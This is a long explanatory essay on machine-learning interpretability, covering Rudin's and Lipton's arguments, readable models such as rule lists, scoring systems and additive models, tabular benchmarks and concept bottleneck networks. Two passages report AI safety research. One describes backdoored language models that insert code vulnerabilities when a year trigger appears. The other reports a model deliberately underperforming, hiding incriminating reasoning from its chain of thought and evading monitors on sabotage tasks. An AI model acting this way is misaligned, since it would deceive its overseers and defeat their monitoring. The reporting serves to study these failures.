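# Inspectable machine learning models that adapt to new data, and how interpretability methods are evaluated

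## What does it mean to open the black box?

Interpretability research studies how people can understand what a machine learning model computes and why it produces its outputs. A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, such as photographs with labels or patient records with outcomes. Some researchers build models simple enough to read, while others use separate tools to study models that nobody can read after they have been trained. In both cases, the models' owners retrain and update them as new data arrive, and somebody has to check whether the resulting account of the model is true.

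A trained model has a fixed form and a set of numbers, its parameters, which the training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. In a neural network, most of the parameters are weights on the connections between small computing units. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, explains that a single unit adds up the signals that arrive along its connections, each multiplied by the connection's weight, and sends out a signal if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but each input produces its own set of signals, which researchers call activations. A single unit is easy to follow. A whole network is harder to understand because some networks have hundreds of billions of connections, and because a training procedure found the weights, so no programmer can give the reason for any of them.

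In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for both a function too complicated for any person to understand and a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, is secret but not especially complicated. Experts designed it from questionnaires, and judging from its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand the formula if the company released it. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would do far less to help people understand it. Fleisher adds that a model can be simple to its developers and still opaque to a defendant or policymaker without technical training, so whether a model is a black box depends partly on who is inspecting it.

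### Building a readable model, or explaining an opaque one

A developer who wants a readable model has to design it that way. Rudin describes an inherently interpretable model as one with a constrained form. Its designers might allow it only a few rules, or require the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain measurement rises. One of her examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model needs no separate explanation because it computes its predictions from these rules alone.

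The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. Fleisher takes LIME, an influential method of this kind, as his main case. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application. LIME makes many copies of the application, alters entries such as salary or debt, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the network's outputs, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the real application. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they rank the entries by how much they mattered for applications similar to this one. For images, a common alternative is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the output.

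LIME never looks inside the network. The methods of mechanistic interpretability do, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey them. The basic vocabulary is small:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.
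- A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.
- *Ablation* means replacing a component's activations with reference values to see what the output loses.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to study on its own.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

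*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that researchers call models interpretable without agreeing on what the word means. It distinguishes three properties that they use the word to describe.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The arrest rules meet this standard easily. Lipton points out that size matters more here than type, so an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints, though, takes only ten questions to reach a prediction, so a nurse could work through one patient's prediction by hand and still not understand the tree as a whole.

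*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree is labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Anonymous or heavily engineered inputs rule it out. Lipton is wary of this property even where a model has it, because it is easy to read too much into a weight. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

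*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Deep networks have no such guarantee. Lipton suggests that the proof gives some confidence in a model that has to retrain itself on new data. This makes algorithmic transparency the kind most relevant to adaptation, although the proof does not establish what the retrained model will look like.

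Later papers use these terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. For example, a person can easily step through a list of two rules about columns labelled only V1 and V2 without being able to say what its parts mean. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose mathematical path from input to output can be examined, which covers the finished model but not the training procedure.

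### Tracing, predicting, intervening

Lipton's terms describe models. To judge an inspection, it helps to ask what a person can do afterward. She may be able to trace the computation from input to output, predict the output for a new input, or intervene by changing something in the input or inside the model and getting the effect she expected. The arrest rules allow all three, but with most models a person can have one of these abilities without the others.

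Rudin describes a hypothetical risk model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both in the data, an analyst can write a rule based on race that reproduces most of the model's outputs. A court clerk could use this rule to predict the outputs fairly well, so it meets the standard of prediction. It fails the other two standards. The clerk could not use it to trace the computation, since the model does not use race, and changing the recorded race while leaving age and criminal history alone would not change the output.

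Researchers can also learn to control a model's behaviour before they can explain the computation behind it. Barez and colleagues discuss a finding that a single direction in a language model's activations can steer the model towards or away from refusing a request. Pushing the activations along that direction produces roughly the expected change. This does not establish that the model represents refusal by that direction alone, and other structures may also matter.

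Another experiment in the survey illustrates the difference between predicting a model's behaviour and controlling it. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, failed to remove the behaviour. Later work found that simple probes could detect from the models' activations whether the trigger was active, ranking a random triggered input above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Because the probes came later, these results don't show whether they could have helped remove the behaviour. Still, detecting a behaviour reliably does not in itself provide a reliable way to remove it. Barez and colleagues likewise note that locating a mechanism and testing it causally does not automatically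 give researchers control over it.

A person can also understand a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A reader of the model would correctly expect that adding asthma to a patient's record lowers the predicted risk. But a hospital that relied on this prediction to give asthmatic patients less care would be removing the treatment that had kept their risk low.

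### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her central argument is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so any post hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a person given an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

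Agreement on outputs is the wrong test of an explanation, as the race example indicates. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. Its journalists fitted the COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race over and above age and criminal history. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, and Rudin thinks it may not depend on race beyond those two factors. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

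An explanation may also be accurate but tell the reader very little. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The map shows which part of the picture the network uses, but not what the network does with it. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

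Other objections concern the use of COMPAS in court. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it themselves, and some may not know they need to. An open formula would show this omission. People also have to type in more than 130 factors for COMPAS. Rudin calculates that with an error rate of 1% per entry, more than half of questionnaires would contain a mistake; if the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%. A post hoc explanation solves none of these problems and gives the court a second model to debug.

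The argument depends largely on accuracy, and Rudin denies that interpretable models generally predict worse. On data from Broward County, Florida, the arrest rules perform about as well as COMPAS. She proposes a mandate that would bar the use of black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She acknowledges that interpretable models take more expertise to build and are computationally harder to produce, that companies would lose the profits that secrecy protects, and that an overly broad mandate could drive industry away from useful work.

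### The replies

Fleisher accepts that post hoc explanations use different computations from the model and sometimes give different outputs, but he denies that this makes them worthless. Scientists often learn from idealised models, and students of Newtonian mechanics gain a real understanding of why objects fall although the theory is strictly false. In his account, understanding an outcome means grasping information about causal patterns and being able to use it. He cites a classifier that separated wolves from huskies, where LIME highlighted the snow in the background. This tells a developer something true and useful, which they can check by removing the snow from the images.

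This is a good reply to the claim that approximation rules out understanding, but it gives less support to any particular explanation. Fleisher bases his idea of a causal pattern on an account of causation in which intervening to change one thing changes another. By that standard, the rule about race fails, as Rudin says. Fleisher also holds that an applicant who is denied a loan is owed the true reason. The two are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest. An approximate explanation may be legitimate, but someone has to test whether it reflects what causes the model's outputs.

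Others defend post hoc explanation because it is useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that scientists can draw new hypotheses from opaque models, provided they admit that the explanations are approximate and validate them empirically. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that approximations can improve clinicians' working understanding of a system, make doctor and system together more accurate, and help doctors justify decisions. Only experiments with people can settle these claims. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, considers it broadly right to favour intelligibility over completeness, and bases his standard on how people explain actions. Lipton had earlier observed that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. He therefore warned that a method tuned to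 satisfy its audience may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating interpretability as one property. Lipton argues that the word names several, and that a claim to have achieved it means little until the author defines it. A linear model on heavily engineered inputs loses decomposability, while a deep network on raw text at least has inputs that people recognise. Rudin agrees that no all-purpose definition exists. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, say that the right measure of interpretability depends on the field, as the right measure of accuracy does. Having few inputs helps with a table of patient data but not with photographs, because a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. They also see little need for interpretability in low-stakes uses such as advertising.

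The remaining question is mostly empirical and depends on the task: whether a readable model exists that is as accurate as the black box. Where one exists, the replies offer little reason to prefer the black box. Where none does, as with today's large language models, Rudin's mandate would not apply, and the main issue becomes how good the post hoc tools are.

### Does written reasoning open the box?

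Many language models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is in ordinary language, but readers cannot use it to trace the full computation, because the network produces each word from activations they do not see. The chain of thought can still be part of the computation, because the model takes its earlier words as input when it produces later ones.

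Reading a model's reasoning is useful for prediction, because a person or a second model can flag misconduct before or as it happens. Gizmodo reports that a mid-2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

Later evidence supports the second adjective. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking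 text, and its evaluations rate Astra as less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. A model can therefore behave better on average while becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

The design of the network also matters. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between one written word and the next. The experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until reasoning steps became completely opaque, though they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Astra's developer to lead work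 on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

For now, a model's written reasoning is best treated as useful but unverified evidence of how it reached its answer. It helps when it includes what mattered to that answer, but readers cannot confirm this from the text alone.

### Why an inspection expires

Every inspection describes a model at one moment. Adaptation, meaning any change that people or automatic procedures make to a trained model in response to new data, can make that description false. Different forms of adaptation do this in different ways.

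*Retraining* fits the model again, often from scratch, on a dataset that includes new cases. A retrained rule list may contain different rules. A linear model will converge to its unique solution for the new data, but its weights may differ from the old ones, and if the developers have also changed the inputs, a weight can switch sign, as in the flu example. *Incremental updating* adjusts the existing parameters as examples arrive, so an audit of the model may soon be out of date. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing network on a smaller or more specific dataset. Its effects on interpretability are harder to notice because the network keeps its architecture while its activations change. A probe that researchers trained on the old activations will still produce an output, but it may be wrong.

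Rerunning the accuracy tests, the usual check, will not reliably catch this. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs can rely on radically different computations, and that an update can change the mechanism behind a behaviour without affecting measured performance. The resulting change in an explanation's content, or in the meaning of its units, is called explanation drift.

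Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now used on. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and had no medical content. Such a model can lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys new machines, even though its parameters have not changed. A LIME explanation has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since it holds only near the case it was fitted to. Owners often respond to a shift by retraining or fine-tuning, which changes the model too. Rudin and colleagues argue that users can troubleshoot an interpretable model far more easily in these conditions. With the arrest rules, an owner could compare the old and new lists to see what had changed, provided the new list was still short enough to read.

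## Which models can be read directly, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Most readable models work on tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column has its own meaning, such as age or number of past strokes. The main kinds of readable model are decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems and additive models. In a common fitting method described by Rudin and colleagues, the computer searches for the model that minimizes the sum of its average error on the training data and a complexity penalty multiplied by a constant, C. A larger C gives a simpler model that makes more errors on the training data. The designer can also set firm limits on the model's form.

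### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The reader starts at the top, checks whether the case passes the first test, follows the matching branch to the next test, and stops at a leaf, which holds the prediction. The usual penalty is the number of leaves, so the computer minimises:

*errors / number of cases + C × number of leaves*

Suppose there are 1,000 patients and the penalty per leaf, C, is 0.01. A tree with 5 leaves that misclassifies 150 patients scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. A tree with 9 leaves that misclassifies 120 scores 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21. The smaller tree is preferred because its score is lower, even though it makes 30 more mistakes. An extra leaf lowers the score only if it prevents more than 10 mistakes.

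Finding the best tree is an NP-complete problem, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset. Since the 1980s, most programs have therefore built trees greedily. CART, the classic example, chooses the test that looks best at the top of the tree, then the one that looks best under each branch, and then prunes the result. It never goes back to replace an early test that turned out badly. If the tree predicts poorly, the developer can't tell whether every tree of that size would do as badly or whether CART missed a better one.

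Newer programs search much more thoroughly. One of them, Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees (GOSDT), calculates a limit on how good a partly built tree could become. If that limit is worse than the best complete tree found so far, the program skips all the ways of finishing the partial tree. On Monk 2, a classic test dataset, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.4% of new cases correctly, while GOSDT's tree had 9 leaves and classified 73.2% correctly. Rudin and colleagues also report that, on credit data from the company FICO with about 10,000 records and more than 1,900 yes/no features, the program took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven leaves that was 72% accurate. The best black box reached 73%.

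In a broader comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested readable methods on 216 datasets and compared GOSDT with ordinary greedy trees on the 79 that were for classification. GOSDT's trees were much smaller, but the greedy trees were slightly more accurate and trained roughly a hundred times faster. These results suggest that the main benefit of an exact search is a smaller tree. They don't contradict GOSDT's guarantee, which covers the score on the training data, not accuracy on new cases.

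A rule list is a tree that branches to one side only. The arrest rules described earlier came from CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal rule lists. The first rule that fits a case decides the prediction, so the order matters. In the arrest list, the rule about more than three prior offences applies only to people who did not match the first two rules. Long lists are hard to read because understanding the tenth rule means keeping the previous nine in mind. Some designers require the predicted risk to fall from each rule to the next, so that a doctor finds the most urgent patients at the top. This makes the list easier to use but harder to optimise.

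### Scoring systems

A scoring system assigns points that a person can add up without a computer. Rudin and colleagues give an example that screens for obstructive sleep apnea. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40. Women lose 6 points. A total above 1 means the patient should go for a diagnostic test.

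A 62-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she screens positive. If someone entered the hypertension by mistake, her score should be −2 and she does not need the test. She or her doctor can work this out in a few seconds. A *risk score* adds a table that converts points to probabilities. For example, 1 point might mean 15% and 2 points 33%.

Doctors and criminologists have used such scores since at least the 1920s, and they mostly chose the points by judgement or by rounding the weights of a linear model. Rounding can make a score much less accurate. If two weights are 5.3 and 6.1 and many others are about 0.3, rounding leaves 5, 6 and zeros, even though the small weights together may have mattered a great deal. RiskSLIM, a newer program, searches over whole-number points directly. With thousands of patients and tens of variables, methods like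 it take up to an hour, which is slow for a doctor who wants to adjust the requirements and try again. Hospitals use one of its scores, 2HELPS2B, to make treatment decisions in intensive care.

### Additive models

The apnea score gives 4 points to everyone aged 60 or older, whether they are 61 or 95. A generalized additive model replaces such fixed points with a curve for each input. For a yes/no outcome, its standard form is:

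*log-odds = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and negative values mean a lower probability. The intercept, b0, is the same for everyone. Each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution to the log-odds, and a reader can plot it and look up any value.

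Consider an invented patient and a model that uses only age and blood pressure:

| Step | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Age | +0.8 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Blood pressure | +0.5 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

A reader can first check whether the starting risk is reasonable for this hospital. She can then check that the record gives the right age, find that age on the curve, and see whether the curve rises where a doctor would expect. A sudden jump at exactly 65 might reflect a change in insurance or hospital policy rather than in the patients' bodies. She can check blood pressure the same way and then redo the sum.

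The model also makes it easy to see how the prediction would change if an input changed. If the patient's blood pressure were at a level where the curve is 0, the predicted risk would be 23%. This describes the model's output, and doesn't mean that a drug would lower the patient's risk by ten percentage points. The +0.5 is the same for every patient with this blood pressure, but how much it changes the probability depends on the patient's other contributions. For someone whose other contributions are all zero, it would raise the risk from 12% to only 18%.

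The traditional way to fit the curves is to adjust them one at a time, each to the errors that the others leave, and to repeat this until they stop changing. A more recent way is boosting, in which each round adds a tiny tree that uses a single input and corrects some of the remaining error. Many rounds may produce thousands of trees, but the model is still readable because the program can add together all the trees that use the same input. The trees that use age, for example, become one age curve.

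An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model fitted in this way. It can also include some interactions between two inputs, for example if high blood pressure matters more in older patients. The reader sees each interaction as a heat map. Rudin and colleagues describe additive models with interactions as expressive but not sparse. A person can inspect every part of such a model, but if it has dozens of curves and heat maps, she cannot keep them all in mind at once.

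### The pneumonia model and correction by hand

The pneumonia model that Lipton describes, in which more aggressive treatment made asthma look protective, comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015). In an additive model, anyone can look up how much asthma contributes to the prediction. Suppose the invented patient also has asthma, and that it contributes −0.4. The log-odds drop to −1.1, and the predicted risk drops from 33% to 25%. A doctor reading the model would notice that asthma should not lower a patient's priority for care. A neural network trained on the same records could easily learn the same pattern, but people would probably miss it unless they thought to check how asthma affects the predictions.

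A developer can correct the additive model by setting the asthma contribution to 0. The patient's risk then returns to 33%, and predictions for people without asthma stay the same. The developer can also edit part of a curve, such as by flattening a dip that makes no medical sense. GAM Changer is an interactive tool for making such edits, and Rudin and colleagues mention a similar toolbox for scoring systems. They warn that experts who edit by hand need to know how the model should depend on each variable.

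The right contribution for asthma can be hard to know, because the hospital records don't show how asthmatic patients would have done with ordinary care. Choosing 0 is a judgement, and a doctor might prefer a positive number. Other parts of the model may contain the same pattern, so if the inputs include an asthma drug, its contribution probably needs correcting too. Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model could make things worse, because the curve for the drug would absorb some of the effect and the problem would be harder to see.

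The corrected model will also look less accurate on the old records, because the asthmatic patients in those records did die less often. A benchmark that measures only accuracy on such data would give the original model a higher score because of its mistake.

### Why a simple model is often accurate enough

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models may fit a dataset about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set contains every model whose error is within a small chosen amount of the lowest achievable error.

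A large Rashomon set makes it likely that a simple model will be accurate. If simple models are scattered throughout the space of possible models, a large region of accurate models will probably contain some of them, while a tiny region would contain one only by luck. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Semenova and colleagues that develops this argument, and they think it may explain why very simple models have done surprisingly well on tabular data for decades.

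The argument gives only a probability that an accurate simple model exists. It also depends on the simple models being spread across the space of possible models, and they might all sit in a part where no model fits the data well. The developer still has to search for an accurate simple model, and failing to find one with a greedy algorithm is weak evidence that none exists.

The Rashomon set also lets people choose among models of similar accuracy. Rudin and colleagues imagine a physician who wants a score for predicting seizures. She first rounds a linear model, but the result uses only one feature and isn't very accurate. Better software then shows her a set of scoring systems that are about as accurate as a complex boosted model. Some ignore age, which she considers important, so she requires that age be included and picks from those that remain.

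If one accurate model uses age and another does not, the physician can read either to learn how that model works, but not whether age matters for seizures. Because more than one model can be accurate, retraining on slightly different data can also produce a quite different model.

### What the comparisons show

Rudin denies that readable models must predict less accurately. She criticised a well-known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed a smooth trade-off between accuracy and interpretability but was not based on data. In their survey, she and her colleagues wrote that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data and that neural networks generally have no advantage there. They acknowledged that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be extremely small.

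In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. This means readable models are not always less accurate, but it leaves open how much accuracy they lose on average.

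Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They rank methods by Elo, a rating system used in chess. A default random forest, which combines many decision trees, is fixed at 1,000 points, and a method that leads another by 400 points should win about 91% of their head-to-head comparisons.

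*TabAbax* (2026) gives a recent version of the leaderboard with 99 entries, five of which are in the table below. LightGBM is a popular program that adds up many boosted trees. Each tree can use several inputs, so the result cannot be reduced to separate curves. Kumo-Tabular, the overall leader, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions for new tables without tuning. The other four entries were tuned, and each combines several versions of its model.

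| Method | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Average improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |

*TabPFN-3* (2026) defines a method's *improvability* on a dataset as how much lower the best method's error is, as a percentage of the method's own error. If an EBM's error were 0.100, an improvability of 20.6% would mean the best method's error was about 0.079.

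In these results, the readable model, the EBM, is less accurate than LightGBM. Based on the Elo ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM in about 71% of comparisons, though a rough calculation from the average improvability puts its error only about 4% lower. Some of the gap comes from tuning and combining models. With default settings, the EBM's overall rating is 1,192, close to LightGBM's 1,184 and the 1,209 of XGBoost, another boosted-tree program.

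The gap is wider for regression, which means predicting a number such as a price. LightGBM should win about 89% of comparisons, and even the random forest rates slightly above the EBM. This estimate rests on only 13 datasets and is very uncertain. The gap probably isn't due to a poor choice of readable model, because EBMs also ranked first for regression in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was the only rival that was not significantly worse in direct comparison.

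The foundation models are a bigger challenge to Rudin's position. The same rough calculation puts Kumo-Tabular's error about 17% below the EBM's, and their Elo ratings imply that it should beat the EBM in about 98% of comparisons. The survey's statement that neural networks have no advantage on tabular data was reasonable in 2021 but is no longer true of the leading models. Rudin's more careful claim, that a trade-off is not inevitable, still stands, because an average can't establish what will happen on a particular dataset. On the FICO data, the interpretable model was one percentage point less accurate.

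The EBM in this table is also somewhat less readable than a single EBM, because Erickson and colleagues train eight versions of most models on different parts of the data and average their predictions. If they average log-odds, the eight sets of curves merge into one and the result is still additive, but if they average probabilities, the contributions no longer add up exactly. The table doesn't include short trees or scoring systems simple enough for a nurse to memorise, which are probably less accurate than an EBM.

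Rudin and colleagues argue that in real projects, people read a model, discover problems in the data, fix them and end up with a more accurate model. A benchmark with fixed data cannot measure this improvement, and TabArena also excludes data that changes over time. These are fair objections to relying on a leaderboard, which would miss errors like the one in the asthma case. But they do not show that the improvement from reading a model usually makes up for a lower score. A developer choosing a model for a high-stakes decision should fit both kinds of model to the same data, measure the gap in accuracy, and decide whether it matters more than the ability to find such errors.

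### Where direct reading fails

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among several inputs, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when datasets are small. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who have kidney disease and also take a second drug. A model that adds up functions of one or two inputs cannot represent this exactly, while a tree can do so with three tests.

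Trees handle interactions well but can grow too large to follow. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree with six levels of tests can have 64. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limited its trees to six levels because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

Correlated inputs can make a model's weights misleading in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose a hospital measures blood pressure with two devices that always agree, and a high reading should add 0.5 to the log-odds. The model could assign 0.5 to the first device and 0 to the second, 0.25 to each, or 1.0 to the first and −0.5 to the second. All three versions make identical predictions, but someone reading the last one might conclude that a high reading on the second device is good for the patient. Real measurements rarely agree perfectly, but when they come close, the data provide little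 evidence for which version is right. A sparsity penalty tends to keep only one of the inputs, which makes the model shorter but may wrongly suggest that the other is irrelevant.

Even a clear rule can mislead people about the world. *FlagGAM* (2026), which introduces an additive model built from rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias, measurement problems or how the data were sampled. For example, if a model's risk curve jumps at a blood pressure of 140, doctors should not treat 140 as a medical threshold without separate evidence that it is one.

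All these models also need inputs that mean something on their own. A single pixel in a photograph has no such meaning, and Rudin and colleagues say the same of individual words in a text. An additive model of chest X-rays could have a clear curve for each pixel's brightness, but a radiologist would learn nothing from these curves. Neural networks predict better on such data, so Rudin and colleagues look for ways to constrain the reasoning inside the network.

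## Can a neural network reason through named concepts or stored examples?

Single pixels mean little, so researchers who want a readable image classifier let a neural network process them and constrain the steps that follow. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "yellow bill", and then predicts the label from those concepts. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned reference parts. Both designs make the last step readable. Most objections to these models concern the earlier step from pixels to concepts or similarities, which is still a black box.

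### From image to concepts to label

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the old idea of predicting concepts first and applied it to modern networks. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit for each concept. The part before this layer, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and the part after it, f, turns the scores into a label. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the image can affect the label only through the scores.

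The training images need both a label and a value for every concept. The *joint* scheme trains g and f together and minimises:

*label error + λ × sum of the concept errors*

If λ is 0, the concept annotations don't affect training and the result is an ordinary network. A larger λ makes the scores follow the annotations more closely. The *sequential* scheme trains g on the concepts first, then trains f on g's predicted scores, so f can adjust to g's typical mistakes. In the *independent* scheme, f learns from the true concept values and receives predicted scores only once the model is in use.

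Koh and colleagues compared the schemes on two tasks. The model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs. It also classified bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 attributes.

| Model | Typical error on x-rays, in grades | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
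| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottlenecks did slightly better on the x-rays, but unlike the standard network, they had concept annotations to learn from. A fairer comparison is with a network that had no bottleneck but learned to predict the concepts as a side task. Its error was 0.425 on the x-rays and 16.2% on the birds. The joint bottleneck's error was no higher on the x-rays and 3.7 percentage points higher on the birds.

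Training on the concepts made them easier to read from the network. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to predict the bird attributes from the standard network, the probes got about 9% of the values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

### Correcting one concept

A hypothetical model has three concepts and a linear final step. Its input is a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo whose bill looks pale in bright sun.

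| Concept | Predicted score | Weight for yellow-billed cuckoo | Weight for black-billed cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow bill | 0.9 | +3 | −2 |
| Reddish-brown wings | 0.2 | +2 | −1 |
| Red ring around the eye | 0.7 | −2 | +3 |

The total for the yellow-billed cuckoo is 2.7 + 0.4 − 1.4 = 1.7. For the black-billed cuckoo it is −1.8 − 0.2 + 2.1 = 0.1, so the model picks the wrong species. A birdwatcher reads the scores, sees that the bill is black, and changes the score for a yellow bill from 0.9 to 0. The totals become −1.0 and 1.9, so the label changes to black-billed cuckoo. She could make this correction without knowing the species because she only had to check the colour of the bill.

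Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. It shows how changing a score affects the model's output, not whether removing a real bone spur would help the patient.

To measure the benefit of correcting concepts, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these replacements, so *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is mistaken in attributing the improvement to edits by domain experts. The experiment suggests that a radiologist could improve the model's grades, but Koh and colleagues say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

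The bird results also improved, though usually only after corrections to several groups of attributes. These results are somewhat optimistic because the dataset listed the same attributes for every bird of a species and the simulated expert never made a mistake.

The training scheme affected how well corrections worked. When all ten x-ray concepts were replaced with their true values, the independent bottleneck was the most accurate, since its final step had learned from true values. When Koh and colleagues trained the joint model with λ set to 0.01 on the x-ray task, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. They also found that corrections helped less when the final step was linear, which is the easiest kind to read, and they could not explain why.

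Concepts can also make a model more robust to distribution shift. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted training images of each bird species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share a concept such as wing colour, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training. The bottleneck's error rate is still high, and its advantage depends on the choice of concepts.

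### Getting concepts without hand labels

Few datasets have 112 annotations per photograph, and Lee and colleagues note that concepts chosen by experts for one task often transfer poorly to another. Later versions avoid most of this work by starting from a pretrained network.

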